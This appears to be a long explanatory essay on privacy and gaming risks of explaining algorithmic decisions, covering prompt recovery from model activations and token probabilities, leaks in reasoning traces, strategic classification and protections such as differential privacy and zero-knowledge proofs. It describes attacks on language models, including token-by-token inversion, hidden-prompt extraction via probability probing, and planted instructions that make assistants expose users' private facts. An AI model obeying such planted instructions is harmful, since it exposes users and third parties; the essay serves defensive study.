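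Even if only one prompt fits a set of activations, someone still has to find it. Trying every possible text is hopeless, but the activations at each position depend only on the words up to that point, so an attacker can recover the text one token at a time:

1. Run the model on each possible first token and keep the one whose activations match.
2. Add each possible second token to it and again keep the match.
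3. Continue to the end of the text.

With a vocabulary of three words and a text of ten, the method takes at most 3 × 10 = 30 trials, although there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible texts. It needs the model's weights and the activations at every position. The proof implies that the activations at the last position alone contain enough information, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method that uses only those to future work.

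Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) tested a slower method on GPT-2, a small, old language model, in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*. The method recovered 97.5 per cent of ten-token prompts exactly. Most of its mistakes were on common function words such as "of", and it recovered content words almost perfectly, so the mistakes would hardly hinder an attacker reading someone's medical question.

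Longer texts and larger models are also vulnerable. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) recovered a 4,112-token medical consultation from a middle layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their reconstruction scored 86.88 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing and wrongly added tokens.

That attack used the model's weights. Dong and colleagues developed another that works without them. They trained a second model to translate activations back into text, and it scored 81.6 on texts of about 1,000 tokens. The attacker must first collect activations for a large amount of her own text, and the method may work less well on subjects that text doesn't cover.

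One attacker they consider is a safety auditor who receives activations to look for dangerous behaviour. Graded disclosure relies on such auditors. A company that gives an auditor activations from real conversations should assume it has given her the conversations themselves, and should ask her for the same confidentiality that the conversations would require. It could avoid the problem by having her use test prompts instead, unless she needs to know how the model treats real users.

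### Prompts recovered from probabilities

Outsiders seldom get activations from a commercial chatbot, but some interfaces return the probabilities of possible next tokens. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can use these probabilities to recover hidden prompts. A hidden prompt might contain a company's standing instructions or facts the chatbot has stored about a user.

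The model computes its probabilities from the activations at its last layer. A few thousand of these probabilities are enough to recover a transformed version of those activations, with the same transformation for every prompt. Nazir and colleagues trained another model to guess prompts from this transformed version. They used probabilities from many steps of the answer, because some parts of a prompt don't affect the output until later in the answer.

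Researchers recovered 60 per cent of programming requests to Llama 2 Chat word for word, compared with 17 per cent for the best earlier method. They recovered 13 per cent of more conversational prompts. For programming requests to Llama 3 Instruct, a newer model, the rate was lower, at about 22 per cent, perhaps because its makers had trained it more thoroughly.

The rise from 17 to 60 per cent overstates what the probabilities add. The earlier method used only the chatbot's text, so the gain comes from both the extra information and a better way of using it. Older methods that used probabilities from only the first step recovered at most 8 per cent of the same prompts, less than the text-only method did. Access to probabilities therefore became a serious risk only when someone found out how to exploit them.

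A company can't hide a model's word probabilities just by leaving them out of its replies. Some interfaces let developers make chosen words more or less likely, so an attacker can work out a word's original probability from how much it must be boosted to become the model's first choice.

### Private details in reasoning traces

A reasoning trace is already text, so anyone who sees it can read the personal data in it without having to invert anything. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green et al., 2025) studied reasoning models acting as personal assistants with access to private facts about their users. The traces often contained those facts. The models accidentally included some of them in their answers, and an attacker could extract others by planting instructions in material that the assistant read. When the models had more room to reason, they were more careful about privacy in their final answers but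 exposed more private facts in their traces.

A model that considers whether to mention a fact will often write that fact in its reasoning trace. Suppose a woman asks an assistant to book a restaurant, and the assistant finds a hospital appointment in her calendar. It may reason that she can't come on Tuesday because of her chemotherapy, then tell the restaurant only that Wednesday would suit her. If the restaurant could read the trace, it would still learn about her treatment.

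If the user is the only person who can read the trace, she learns nothing new about herself, and she may be glad to see why the assistant chose Wednesday. But her calendar could also contain a friend's diagnosis, and her emails were written by people who never agreed to let an assistant use them. A trace made from this material exposes other people's data even when only the user sees it, though she could usually have looked up that data herself.

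It is harder to decide whether to show traces to a developer who sells a service built on someone else's model. She may need them to find out why the service fails, but her users may not realise that she can read them. Hiding raw traces from her reduces the risk to users' privacy but doesn't eliminate it, because attackers have recovered hidden traces before and the company that runs the model may also store them.

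### Readings for the user and activations for others

Someone who uses a dashboard like TalkTuner is asking for information about herself. She already knows what she typed, so if the display shows "adult, college-educated", she learns what the model inferred from her words. Nobody else learns anything unless they can see her screen.

The same reading is more dangerous when someone other than the user sees it. A shop that runs a chatbot could raise its prices for a customer the model classifies as rich. The customer may never have mentioned money, so an inferred income is new personal data, even when it is wrong, and a company that logs it has more data to protect.

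Activations can reveal the conversation, but each of TalkTuner's 72 profiles could come from a vast number of different conversations. The display could reveal much more if outsiders could choose what it measured. A probe returns a weighted sum of a layer's activations, so someone who applied as many independent probes as there are activations, and saw the exact results, could solve for every activation and then try to recover the text. A company can prevent this by offering only a few fixed readings, shown as rounded labels.

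Little research exists on how much personal data leaks in practice when a chatbot shows users what it infers about them. Most of the attacks that Oksuz and colleagues surveyed concern tables of data or images, and they found hardly any mature research on explanations of text or language models. The attacks on activations and probabilities show what an outsider can do with raw numbers, but they don't measure how much a handful of labels leaks. Results for credit models can't be used to estimate this, since even there the same kind of explanation exposed some people on one dataset and almost nobody on another. A company that wants to show users these inferences would have to attack its own display with and without them, and count how many more people it could identify when they were shown.

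## Whether people use disclosure to game the system

An explanation that exposes nobody's data can still do harm if people can use it to get decisions they shouldn't get. Lenders, tax offices and police forces often give this as their reason for secrecy. People game a model when they change the inputs it measures without changing the underlying quality those inputs are meant to indicate.

The toy lender uses income, missed payments and years at an address to predict who will repay. The applicant it refused scored 4 and needed 6. If she learns that each year at an address adds a point, she can claim five years instead of three and score 4 − 3 + 5 = 6. This is gaming, because she is no more likely to repay. But if the lender counts only the past year's missed payments, and she pays every debt on time for a year, she scores 4 − 0 + 4 = 8, including the extra year at her address. She may have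 done it only to get the loan, but she has probably become a better borrower.

### Four conditions for gaming

The legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that organisations exaggerate the threat. In their view, a disclosure can't seriously increase harmful gaming unless four things are true at once:

- The model relies on loose stand-ins for what the decision-maker cares about.
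- The disclosure concerns things that people can change.
- Changing them costs less than the better decision is worth.
- The change improves a person's result without making her more deserving of it.

A software company that screens job applicants by their subscriptions to computer magazines uses a weak indicator of skill, and anyone can subscribe. If it used grades from programming courses instead, most applicants would have to learn to program in order to look good.

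Disclosure doesn't help people game a model when it reveals facts they can't change. A short applicant for a job stacking shelves can't make herself taller after learning that the model prefers tall people, but she can point out that short people reach the bottom shelves more easily. People also can't change which outcome a model is designed to predict. A parole model might predict rearrest because good data on violent crime are scarce. Publishing that choice doesn't help a prisoner game the model, and it lets the public object that rearrest is a poor measure of violence.

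Many other tricks have drawbacks that make them not worth using. If a model flags people who pay cash for last-minute flights as possible drug smugglers, smugglers could book early by credit card, but that leaves a trail and may not suit the way they work. Models that combine many facts are even harder to game, because people can't tell from a list of the facts which combination of changes would help. A counterfactual removes much of this difficulty because it shows people a change that works. Cofone and Strandburg do not discuss that problem at length, and it matters for anyone who wants to explain effects. The toy lender could reduce the risk by offering counterfactuals only about facts it checks.

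Cofone and Strandburg doubt that disclosure makes much difference to lying on forms, which seems the most obvious way to game a lender. A form that asks how long someone has lived at her address already suggests that the answer counts. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a supporting case in which a census added a question about flat-screen televisions. People evidently guessed what the question was for, and under-reported owning one by 16 per cent in a follow-up survey to look poorer.

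If any of the four conditions fails, Cofone and Strandburg would give little weight to gaming as a reason for secrecy. If all four hold, they would still ask whether the benefits of disclosure outweigh the gaming, and whether the organisation could use a better measure. Their argument rests on examples and theory, so it can identify which disclosures are safe in principle but can't establish how often people game the others.

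### When fooling the model corrects a mistake

Someone who fools a model may get the decision she should have had anyway, as when a job applicant changes her name on a form to get past a biased screening model. If all 60 recent arrivals whom the toy lender refused fooled its formula and got loans, 40 would repay and 20 would not. If all 120 settled applicants it refused did the same, 40 would repay and 80 would not.

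Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, use this idea to narrow down where gaming matters. A very accurate model is usually hard to fool. A charity that requires ten hours of volunteering a week for five years will attract few impostors, whereas a single ten-hour stint is easy to fake and is weak evidence of commitment. A very inaccurate model makes so many mistakes that there is no reason to assume the people who fool it deserve to be refused. Gaming is therefore mainly a concern for models of middling accuracy. Cofone and Strandburg concede that, in this middle range, a secret model that people could game if it were disclosed is sometimes the best available, because a better one would be too expensive or too difficult to build.

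They also suggest a way to test whether an organisation is sincerely worried about gaming. Gaming leads to undeserved approvals, so the organisation's claim to be worried is weak if it already tolerates many of them.

### Fraud, tax and other contests

The case for secrecy is strongest when the people a model judges are trying to defeat it. Suppose a bank checks every card payment above 500 euros. A thief who learns this can make two payments of 400 euros. He has changed his behaviour with almost no effort and stolen more, so all four conditions hold. Honest cardholders gain very little from knowing the exact figure.

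The US Internal Revenue Service scores tax returns to decide which to audit, and keeps both the formula and the scores secret. If it published the signs it looks for, people whose returns showed none of them would learn that they could cheat with little risk. Cheating could then increase even if nobody altered a return to hide one of the signs.

Even an accurate measure can fail once the people being measured learn about it. For example, visiting a gang's secret meeting place may be excellent evidence of membership, but if the gang finds out that the police are watching, it can meet somewhere else.

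Some agencies stretch the argument much further. Cofone and Strandburg quote a police spokesperson in Baltimore County who would not disclose even the legal requirements for using a phone-tracking device, saying this might reveal how officers used it. Knowing whether the police need a warrant does not help anyone much in evading the device.

A chatbot that limits what it tells children also has users who want to get around those limits. If it shows a live estimate of the user's age, a fourteen-year-old can rephrase her messages until the display changes to "adult". Her writing style is only loosely related to her age, and she can easily change it. The company could make this harder by not updating the estimate after every message.

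### Who receives the disclosure

The data scientist Eli Talbert argues in *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (The Regulatory Review, June 2026) that the risk of gaming depends on who learns how a model makes decisions. Regulators have no application of their own to improve, but the people the model judges do, and they can adapt faster than an institution can revise its model.

Talbert would withhold detailed criteria from people who have strong reasons to game the model, the technical ability to work out how inputs affect results, and a gap to exploit between what the model measures and what it is for. He would still tell them that an organisation used an algorithm and what general kinds of information the algorithm considered, and he wants them to have meaningful recourse.

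Talbert's main example is credit scoring, where an industry now helps people raise their scores without becoming more creditworthy. Cofone and Strandburg point to Canadian banks, which disclose how they assess mortgage risk. The two saw no gaming there, because income, employment and savings are hard to fake. Both views may be right, since credit scoring uses facts as different as a person's salary and how many credit cards they have. That is a reason to decide fact by fact what to disclose. Talbert's conditions leave out how hard a change is to make and whether it makes someone a better borrower, so they could justify withholding advice to pay debts on time.

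### Strategic classification

Computer scientists study the same conflict under the name strategic classification. In the standard model, due to Hardt and colleagues (2016), a decision-maker publishes a rule and people then change their details if the result is worth the cost. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, write the choice of a person with details x as

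Δ(x) = the u that maximises f(u) − c(x, u)

Here u is the details she presents, f(u) is +1 if the rule approves them and −1 if it refuses them, and c is the cost of changing them. Approval is worth 2 more than refusal, so she changes her details only if c is less than 2.

Suppose each extra point on the toy lender's score costs an applicant 1 unit, so nobody will add more than about two points. Suppose also that applicants will repay if and only if their honest score is at least 6. The lender can publish its pass mark or leave applicants to guess it.

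| Pass mark | What applicants believe | Honest scores the lender gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 6, published | 6 | 4 to 6, wrongly approved |
| 8, published | 8 | None |
| 8, hidden | 7 | 6 to 8, wrongly refused |
| 8, hidden | 9 | 6 to 7, wrongly refused |
| 6, hidden | 5 | None |

If a lender publishes a pass mark of 6, applicants may game it. Publishing a mark of 8 prevents this because only good borrowers can reach it. But if the lender keeps the mark of 8 secret and applicants guess 7, good borrowers stop at 7 and the lender refuses them. A guess of 7.9 would have the same result, so a tiny error by applicants can lead to a large one by the lender.

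Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as a rule's error rate when people have to guess the rule minus its error rate when they know it. They measured it with 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper, using a rule designed to withstand gaming. Hiding the rule lowered the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when simulated applicants had seen only a few other people's results, and by about 4 points when they had seen 4,096.

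Secrecy was also unfair to people with few useful contacts. One simulated applicant would have got a loan if she had given her real details. All but one of her contacts on the site had been refused loans, so she misjudged the lending rule, changed her details and was refused too.

The price of opacity can also be negative, as in the last row of the toy table, where the lender makes no mistakes because it uses a lower pass mark and applicants guess too low. But this result depends on applicants not knowing the mark. If it leaks, the lender gets the result in the first row. Leaks are likely enough, since volunteers in Germany have pooled their data to try to reconstruct the secret credit score of the company SCHUFA.

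In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) studied a decision-maker who keeps revising a hidden rule while people respond to an average of past rules, as students do when they look at earlier years' admission cut-offs. They proved that, in the worst case, hiding the current rule multiplies the decision-maker's mistakes by one of two factors. The first is 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how long people remember old rules. This factor is 10 when γ is 0.9, leaving out constant factors. The second is the number of different profiles that people can alter to look like the same one.

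These results undermine the assumption that secrecy always protects accuracy, but they don't show that a real lender would gain by publishing its rule. No applicant in the Prosper experiment was a real person responding to a real rule, and the correct answers came from the site's own risk scores, not from whether people repaid.

### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues recruited 1,557 people in Kenya to install an app that recorded how they used their phones, as some digital lenders' apps do. In some weeks the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them as, for example, high earners. Some participants saw only this offer, while others also saw the payment formula in plain words, such as 5 shillings more for every 10 calls made, and had sliders that showed how different behaviour would change the payment.

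Disclosure reduced the predictive performance of ordinary formulas by 23 per cent on average. For formulas that allowed for how easily people could change each behaviour, the loss was about 8 per cent. Participants found it easier to change how many texts they sent than how many calls they received, which depends on other people. This supports the idea that people game a system less when doing so is harder, and it shows that a decision-maker can reduce gaming by choosing what to measure.

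The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), a newer version of the study, uses the participants' behaviour to predict how disclosure would affect the errors of two final, ordinary formulas. For income, disclosure would raise the typical error, measured in dollars of payment, from $3.57 to $3.88, or by about 9 per cent. For scores on an intelligence test, it would raise the error only from $4.97 to $4.99. With the more robust formulas, the error would rise by a cent or less in both cases.

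Disclosure reduced accuracy in Kenya, whereas secrecy reduced it in the Prosper simulation. This may be partly because real people respond less predictably than simulated ones. According to *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021), Kenyan participants who saw the formula tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, though by widely varying amounts, while those who didn't see it often failed to move in the right direction. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) also found evidence in user studies that people misjudge how much each fact counts. In theory, such mistakes can help or harm the decision-maker. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) cites that paper and other recent evidence that people depart substantially from the rational behaviour most of the theory assumes.

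The Kenyan experiment measured how well people can game a formula when someone pays them to try. It can't show how many loan applicants would game one, because applicants might have more to gain but could also face penalties for lying.

### Gaming an unfair rule

Van den Boom (2026), in *The right to game AI-systems*, defends gaming itself. She proposes a right to game models in areas such as insurance, health and welfare, as a thought experiment to challenge the usual view of gaming as cheating. The right excludes malicious exploitation. For example, a driver whose insurer tracks her car may see her premium rise, with only a vague reference to driving style as an explanation. Van den Boom thinks the driver should be able to learn how the system works and adjust to it. She also thinks companies use the fear of gaming to protect their power over people like the driver.

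Much of this behavior is easy to accept, because a driver who brakes more gently after learning that hard braking counts has probably become safer. It is harder to judge a person who deceives a system that treats her unfairly. A recent arrival who would repay her loan has a real grievance against the toy lender's address rule, and if she overstates how long she has lived at her address, the lender loses nothing on her loan.

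Gaming may also harm applicants who don't do it. When the lender raised its pass mark from 6 to 8 to defeat gaming, a good borrower with an honest score of 7 had to inflate it by a point or lose the loan. Public programmes can also lose a lot of money. Björkegren and colleagues cite research on Colombia, where local officials learned the rule for deciding who qualified for a social programme. The manipulation that followed was worth 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget.

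A right to game the system might not help the people it is meant for, either. Cofone and Strandburg warn that advantaged groups often have more money and other resources to game a model, even one that already treats them better. They would accept some gaming by a disadvantaged group if the disclosure also led to a fairer model.

Giving people the chance to challenge a rule seems a better defence of disclosure than a general right to deceive. If a lender counts years at an address, a newcomer who lies about how long she has lived at hers may get a loan, at the risk of a fraud charge, but the next newcomer will face the same rule. If the lender has to disclose the rule, both can challenge it openly.

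## Whether technical protections remove the conflict

A lender that has to disclose its rule may hope to limit the damage by making its explanations less precise, training its model so that no single customer's record has much effect on it, or proving a claim about the model without showing the model to anyone. Each method protects somebody, but not always the person or secret that disclosure puts at risk.

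### Five ways to get hold of an explanation

Oksuz and colleagues sort attacks by how the attacker obtains the explanation, because a protection that blocks one route often leaves the others open.

| Route | Example with the toy lender | Protections that can help |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the service | A copier applies for a loan and reads her refusal letter | Less precise explanations, limits on applications |
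| Deriving an explanation from ordinary outputs | A copier compares the decisions on 30 applications | Protection for the decisions as well |
| Getting someone else's report | A thief finds the applicant's letter in the bin | Encryption, access control, early deletion |
| Using inside access | A contractor who debugs the model takes its gradients home | Restrictions on what staff and auditors can remove |
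| Studying a published description of the whole model | A rival downloads a simplified decision tree | Testing for leaks before publication |

If the lender stopped explaining its refusals, it would block only people who copy the model using their own refusal letters. It could not recall a decision tree that people had already downloaded. Oksuz and colleagues found no protection that covers all five routes. They want anyone who claims to have made explanations private to say what the method protects and which route it closes.

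### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can change what an organisation releases. Suppose x is the toy lender's list of past customers, and y is the same list with one customer added, removed or altered. A training method M that includes some randomness can produce many different models from the same list. It is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

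Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(y) ∈ S]

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger privacy. When ε is 0.1, one customer's record can make any result at most 1.11 times as likely. When ε is 1 the factor is 2.72, and when ε is 10 it is about 22,000.

The formula also limits membership inference. With ε at 1, an attacker who wrongly flags 1 per cent of outsiders can identify at most 2.7 per cent of the people in the training data. The strongest attack in Pawelczyk and colleagues' study of counterfactuals identified 5.13 per cent, which an ε of 1 would rule out. An ε of 10 would in theory allow an attacker to identify nearly everyone, although real attacks are usually much weaker.

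To train a neural network this way, developers usually cap the effect of each record at every training step and then add random noise.

An explanation computed only from a differentially private model has the same privacy guarantee as the model. Let g be the method that turns a model into an explanation. For any set T of explanations, g(M(x)) is in T exactly when the model M(x) is one of the models that g maps into T. The differential privacy inequality holds for that set of models, so it also holds for the explanations. This argument requires that g not use the customers' records again. A lender that explains a refusal by showing similar past customers breaks this condition.

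Differential privacy protects the people whose records trained the model, but not the person who receives the explanation. Suppose the toy lender retrains with differential privacy and gets the same weights, 2, −3 and 1. The refused applicant's Shapley values are still −2, −1.5 and −1, and anyone who also knows the weights and averages can still calculate her income from those values. Her record was never in the training data, so the noise added in training didn't hide it. Someone trying to copy the model can also still work out its formula from three exact counterfactuals, because differential privacy doesn't hide the model itself.

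*Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Dara and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker could infer people's sex, race or age from feature attributions. Differentially private training reduced the attacker's success in 44 per cent of cases and increased it in the rest. Stricter privacy budgets (lower values of ε) did not help. On credit card data, private training also reduced the model's accuracy from 75 per cent to 63 per cent when ε was about 1, and to 38 per cent when ε was 0.01, which is worse than random guessing.

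### What private training costs

The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the model and the data. *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles* (Allana, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) covers random forests, which are collections of decision trees that vote on the answer. The forests were tested on data about incomes, credit card defaults, reoffending and student dropout, with privacy budgets (ε) from 0.001 to 1. Accuracy fell at the strictest budgets but came close to that of ordinary forests when ε was 1.

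Membership attacks on the private forests did no better than guessing. This is limited evidence for private training, because the same attack also failed on three of the four ordinary forests. These forests choose the questions in their trees at random instead of fitting them to the data, so they memorise little even without private training. The attack worked only on the ordinary forest trained on the student data, and private training stopped it.

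The explanations were lists of conditions, such as a credit card bill of no more than $434.50. With 1,000 trees, explanations from private and ordinary forests mentioned nearly the same facts, with an overlap between 0.88 and 1, where 1 means identical. With ten trees, the overlap was between 0.39 and 0.87. Part of this difference arises because explanations from 1,000 trees are long and mention most of the facts anyway.

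The thresholds changed more, by an average of 0.19 to 0.49 on a scale where 1 is the largest change observed for that fact. Applicants might care about this most, since the threshold tells them how much to change. The size of the shift didn't depend on the privacy budget, so some of it may come from the random way these forests are built. If the lender makes its decisions with the private forest, an explanation with a shifted threshold still correctly describes the model used, so the applicant is worse off only if that model leads to worse decisions.

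Ezzeddine and colleagues found a more worrying result for counterfactuals. They trained neural networks on brainwave recordings with different privacy budgets and measured how well membership attacks worked with and without counterfactuals.

| Privacy budget ε | Model's accuracy | Attacker's accuracy without counterfactuals | Attacker's accuracy with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No private training | 96% | 58% | 77% |
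| 10 | 90% | 57% | 68% |
| 5 | 88% | 38% | 74% |
| 3 | 87% | 27% | 79% |
| 1 | 82% | 26% | 43% |

When ε was 3, an attacker with counterfactuals did slightly better against the protected model than against an unprotected one. This is probably because the method for generating counterfactuals had also learned from the private records, so the model's privacy guarantee did not cover its explanations. The table includes attack accuracies below 50 per cent, which is worse than guessing, so it is more useful for comparing the two attacks than for judging how much either reveals.

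Private training reduced accuracy much more on a second dataset, where the network identified a building from Wi-Fi signals. Accuracy fell from 100 per cent to 86 per cent when ε was 10, and to 40 per cent when ε was 1. The quality of the counterfactuals declined less. On the brainwave data, they remained about as close to the original records as they were without private training.

A lender could also generate counterfactuals with differential privacy. According to Oksuz and colleagues, one such method made copying a model almost as hard as it would be without counterfactuals, while preserving some of their usefulness. A copier can still learn from the decisions themselves.

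### Rounding the toy lender's advice

Rounding is a much simpler protection. The refused applicant's exact counterfactual for missed payments is a third of a payment instead of one. Suppose the lender rounds the third to zero but leaves her other two counterfactuals exact: 3,000 euros a month instead of 2,000, or five years at her address instead of three.

A copier who reads this letter thinks that one missed payment fewer is worth the same as 1,000 euros more or two more years. She therefore infers weights of 2, −2 and 1, and a pass mark of 7:

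2 × income − 2 × missed payments + years ≥ 7

Her copy makes mistakes. For an applicant who earns 4,000 euros, has missed two payments and has lived at his address for three years, she calculates 8 − 4 + 3 = 7 and approves the loan. The real score is 8 − 6 + 3 = 5, so the lender refuses it.

The refused applicant still gets advice that works. With no missed payments she scores 7, one more than she needs.

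The copier can correct her mistake with a second application in which she changes only the number of missed payments, from one to two. The letter now says that she needs an income of 4,500 euros instead of 3,000. One more missed payment therefore offsets 1,500 euros of income, which gives the true ratio of −3 to 2. To prevent this, the lender has to round every number. If it rounds incomes up to the next thousand, the second letter says 5,000 euros and the copier's estimate is wrong again. She can improve it with further applications, so rounding slows copying but doesn't prevent it.

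The direction of rounding matters to honest applicants. Someone who needs 3,400 euros but is told 3,000 will get her pay rise, apply again and be refused again. Rounding up to 4,000 gives her advice that works, but may discourage her from applying when she could already succeed.

### Noise, clipping and masking

A company can protect feature attributions by adding random noise, capping extreme values (clipping) or hiding some of the numbers (masking). *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods on 15 kinds of explanation for image classifiers. The methods reduced membership leakage by 46.5 to 95 per cent, while the explanations lost at most 3.3 per cent of their usefulness on average. Combining the methods gave the best results.

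This result may not carry over to short forms, as the toy lender shows. Its gradient for someone who scores 6 is (0.5, −0.75, 0.25), with a spread of 0.875. The spread for someone who scores 10 is about 0.004. If the lender clips the gradients by capping every number at 0.05 in either direction, the first person's gradient becomes (0.05, −0.05, 0.05). Its spread falls to about 0.007 while the second person's stays at about 0.004, so a small amount of noise would hide the difference. But the first person can no longer see that a missed payment counts three times as much as a year at her address. An image explanation has many more numbers, so it can probably lose detail in some of them and still show which part of the picture mattered.

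Adding noise to finished explanations can also protect the person who receives them, which private training doesn't do. In their 2025 comparison, Allana and colleagues ran 128 attacks on explanations with added noise. The attacker's success rate fell in all but nine cases, by as much as 49 percentage points, and was often close to the rate expected from guessing. The model did not change, so it lost no accuracy.

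The study also found that the noisy explanations were mostly as faithful to the model as the originals. This is surprising because the noise was strong enough to hide a person's sex or race from the attacker. The faithfulness tests may not measure everything a reader needs, and nobody asked applicants whether the noisy explanations helped them.

If a company adds fresh noise every time someone requests the same explanation, a user can request it 100 times and average the answers, which cuts the typical error to a tenth of its original size. The company can prevent this by generating the noise once and storing the result.

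Noise may be much less effective against copying. Oksuz and colleagues cite an experiment in which a simple disturbance of the explanations changed the copied model's accuracy by only 0.49 percentage points on one set of images and 0.65 on another. The disturbed explanations kept enough structure for the copier to learn from. This is consistent with the results from *DeepLeak*, because a copier and someone looking for a customer's record use different parts of an explanation.

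Protecting only the predictions also fails. The MemGuard defence alters a model's confidence scores to counter membership attacks, but it doesn't change the model's explanations. Liu and colleagues attacked a protected model with the help of those explanations, and their attacks still scored between 0.872 and 0.885 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A company that releases both predictions and explanations therefore has to test them together.

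### Query limits, access control and deletion

A limit on applications works best when each answer reveals little. If the toy lender answers only "approved" or "refused" and accepts three applications from each person, a copier needs about ten people to collect her 30 answers. But if the lender sends three exact counterfactuals in a letter, she can copy the model from that one letter, so even a limit of one application per person won't stop her.

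Monitoring has the same weakness. Software can flag an account that sends thousands of unusual requests, but an attacker's single request for reasons looks like one from any customer who was refused. An attacker can also spread requests over many accounts, as Anthropic has accused some companies of doing to copy Claude.

Neither measure protects the applicant whose letter is in the bin. For stolen reports, Oksuz and colleagues recommend ordinary security: encrypting stored reports, checking who opens them, limiting staff access to what their work requires, and deleting reports after a fixed time. A list of attributions needs the same protection as the application it came from.

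Deletion can hurt the person it is supposed to protect. The woman who was refused a phone contract in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* was still in court more than five years after she first won her case, and she needed evidence of how the company had scored her. A lender could delete the explanation but keep the application and the exact version of the model, so that it could recalculate the explanation in a dispute. The application would need the same protection for as long as the lender kept it.

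### Proving a claim about a secret model

Cryptography offers a different kind of protection because it can let people check a claim about a model without seeing the model. This addresses the risk that a lender lies about its formula, or uses one formula for decisions and another for explanations.

Before taking any applications, the lender publishes a commitment, which is a scrambled version of its weights and pass mark combined with a long random number. Nobody can work out the weights from the commitment, and the lender cannot later find different weights that match it. Without the random number, the toy formula is so simple that a copier could scramble every likely set of weights and look for a match.

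The lender then uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the applicant that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the weights. An honest lender can always convince an honest applicant, and a dishonest lender has almost no chance of proving something false.

For a formula as simple as the toy lender's, the idea is fairly easy to follow. Some kinds of commitment let anyone multiply a hidden number by a known one, or add two hidden numbers together, without revealing them. The applicant knows her own data, so she can take the commitments to the three weights and calculate

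2 × hidden income weight + 1 × hidden missed-payment weight + 3 × hidden address weight = hidden score

The lender then proves that the hidden score is below the pass mark. It shouldn't reveal the score, because someone trying to copy the model could use a score of 4 to write an equation for the three weights.

In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll and colleagues proposed that organisations use cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to show that they had applied the same rule to everyone, even where the rule had to stay secret. Such a proof would help a loan applicant who suspects that the lender made up a rule for her. But the lender could still apply a bad rule to everyone, and she would not learn the rule from the proof.

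Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, extended the method to explanations. They used a version of LIME, the method based on altered inputs. Their system works as follows:

1. The bank commits to its model and to the settings of the explanation method.
2. A customer sends her data and a random number. The bank combines her number with one it has already committed to and uses the result to choose the altered inputs, so neither side can pick convenient ones.
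3. The bank returns its decision, the explanation, and a proof that both came from the committed model.
4. The customer checks the proof on her own computer.

With standard LIME, the bank needed at most about a minute and a half to produce the proof for a neural network, and the customer needed about 0.12 seconds to check it. These networks had only two layers of 16 units. Checking is quick partly because verifying an answer is often easier than finding it.

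A bank could still cheat by training a model that makes biased decisions but produces innocent-looking explanations. The proof would confirm only that those explanations came from the committed model. It would also be valid for an applicant whose file contained a clerical error, because it shows that the bank processed the data correctly, not that the data was accurate.

Proving the explanation true would not have helped the man from the wrong postcode either. The lender told him truthfully that he would get the loan if he earned 4,000 euros a month, and it could have proved this. He needed proof that his result would have been the same in any other postcode, which the lender could not have produced. Letting applicants choose which statement the lender proves would therefore be an improvement, although each answer would reveal a little more of the formula.

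A proof also doesn't make an explanation harder to exploit. Yadav and colleagues guarantee only that the proof leaks nothing beyond the decision and the explanation. If the toy lender attached a proof to its exact counterfactuals, someone copying the model would also know that the counterfactuals were correct.

### Proofs for language models

Proofs take much longer for chatbots, although the motive is the same. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) aimed to let a company prove that an output came from its model while keeping the weights a trade secret. According to *DiFR* (2025), that system takes about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. Another system, zkLLM, needed 803 seconds to prove each pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, so proving a 2,000-token answer would have taken about 18 days.

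Researchers have since reduced the computation these proofs require, often by proving less or relying on stronger assumptions. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for zkLLM to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper's own method takes milliseconds, but its security depends on an assumption about how different models' activations differ rather than on standard cryptography. *Sable* (2026) presents proofs suited to auditing models whose weights are already public. These proofs are not zero-knowledge, so if a company used them for a secret model, about 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak the weights.

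*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes the most ambitious recent system. The company commits to its weights, its hidden instructions and its rule for choosing words. It runs the chatbot as usual and afterwards proves that randomly chosen parts of the computation were correct. If half of the work was wrong, ten random checks would all miss the errors with probability (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand. Song uses at least 153 checks because a dishonest company could keep trying until the random selection missed its errors.

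A proof for a very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, took 450 seconds. Song has not yet proved that this faster version of the system is fully zero-knowledge.

Under the default settings, a company could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the words, and still pass. Song chose this limit because common ways of saving money, such as secretly switching to a cheaper model, affect nearly all of the computation and so would be caught. Lowering the limit to a tenth makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work. Under either setting, a company could probably change one important word and still pass.

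The traveller whose chatbot told her that no direct flights were available could use such a proof to confirm that the company had not substituted a cheaper model. She still would not learn that the model had guessed her income, because activations, hidden instructions and reasoning all stay secret. The first version also leaves out the summaries of reasoning that users see.

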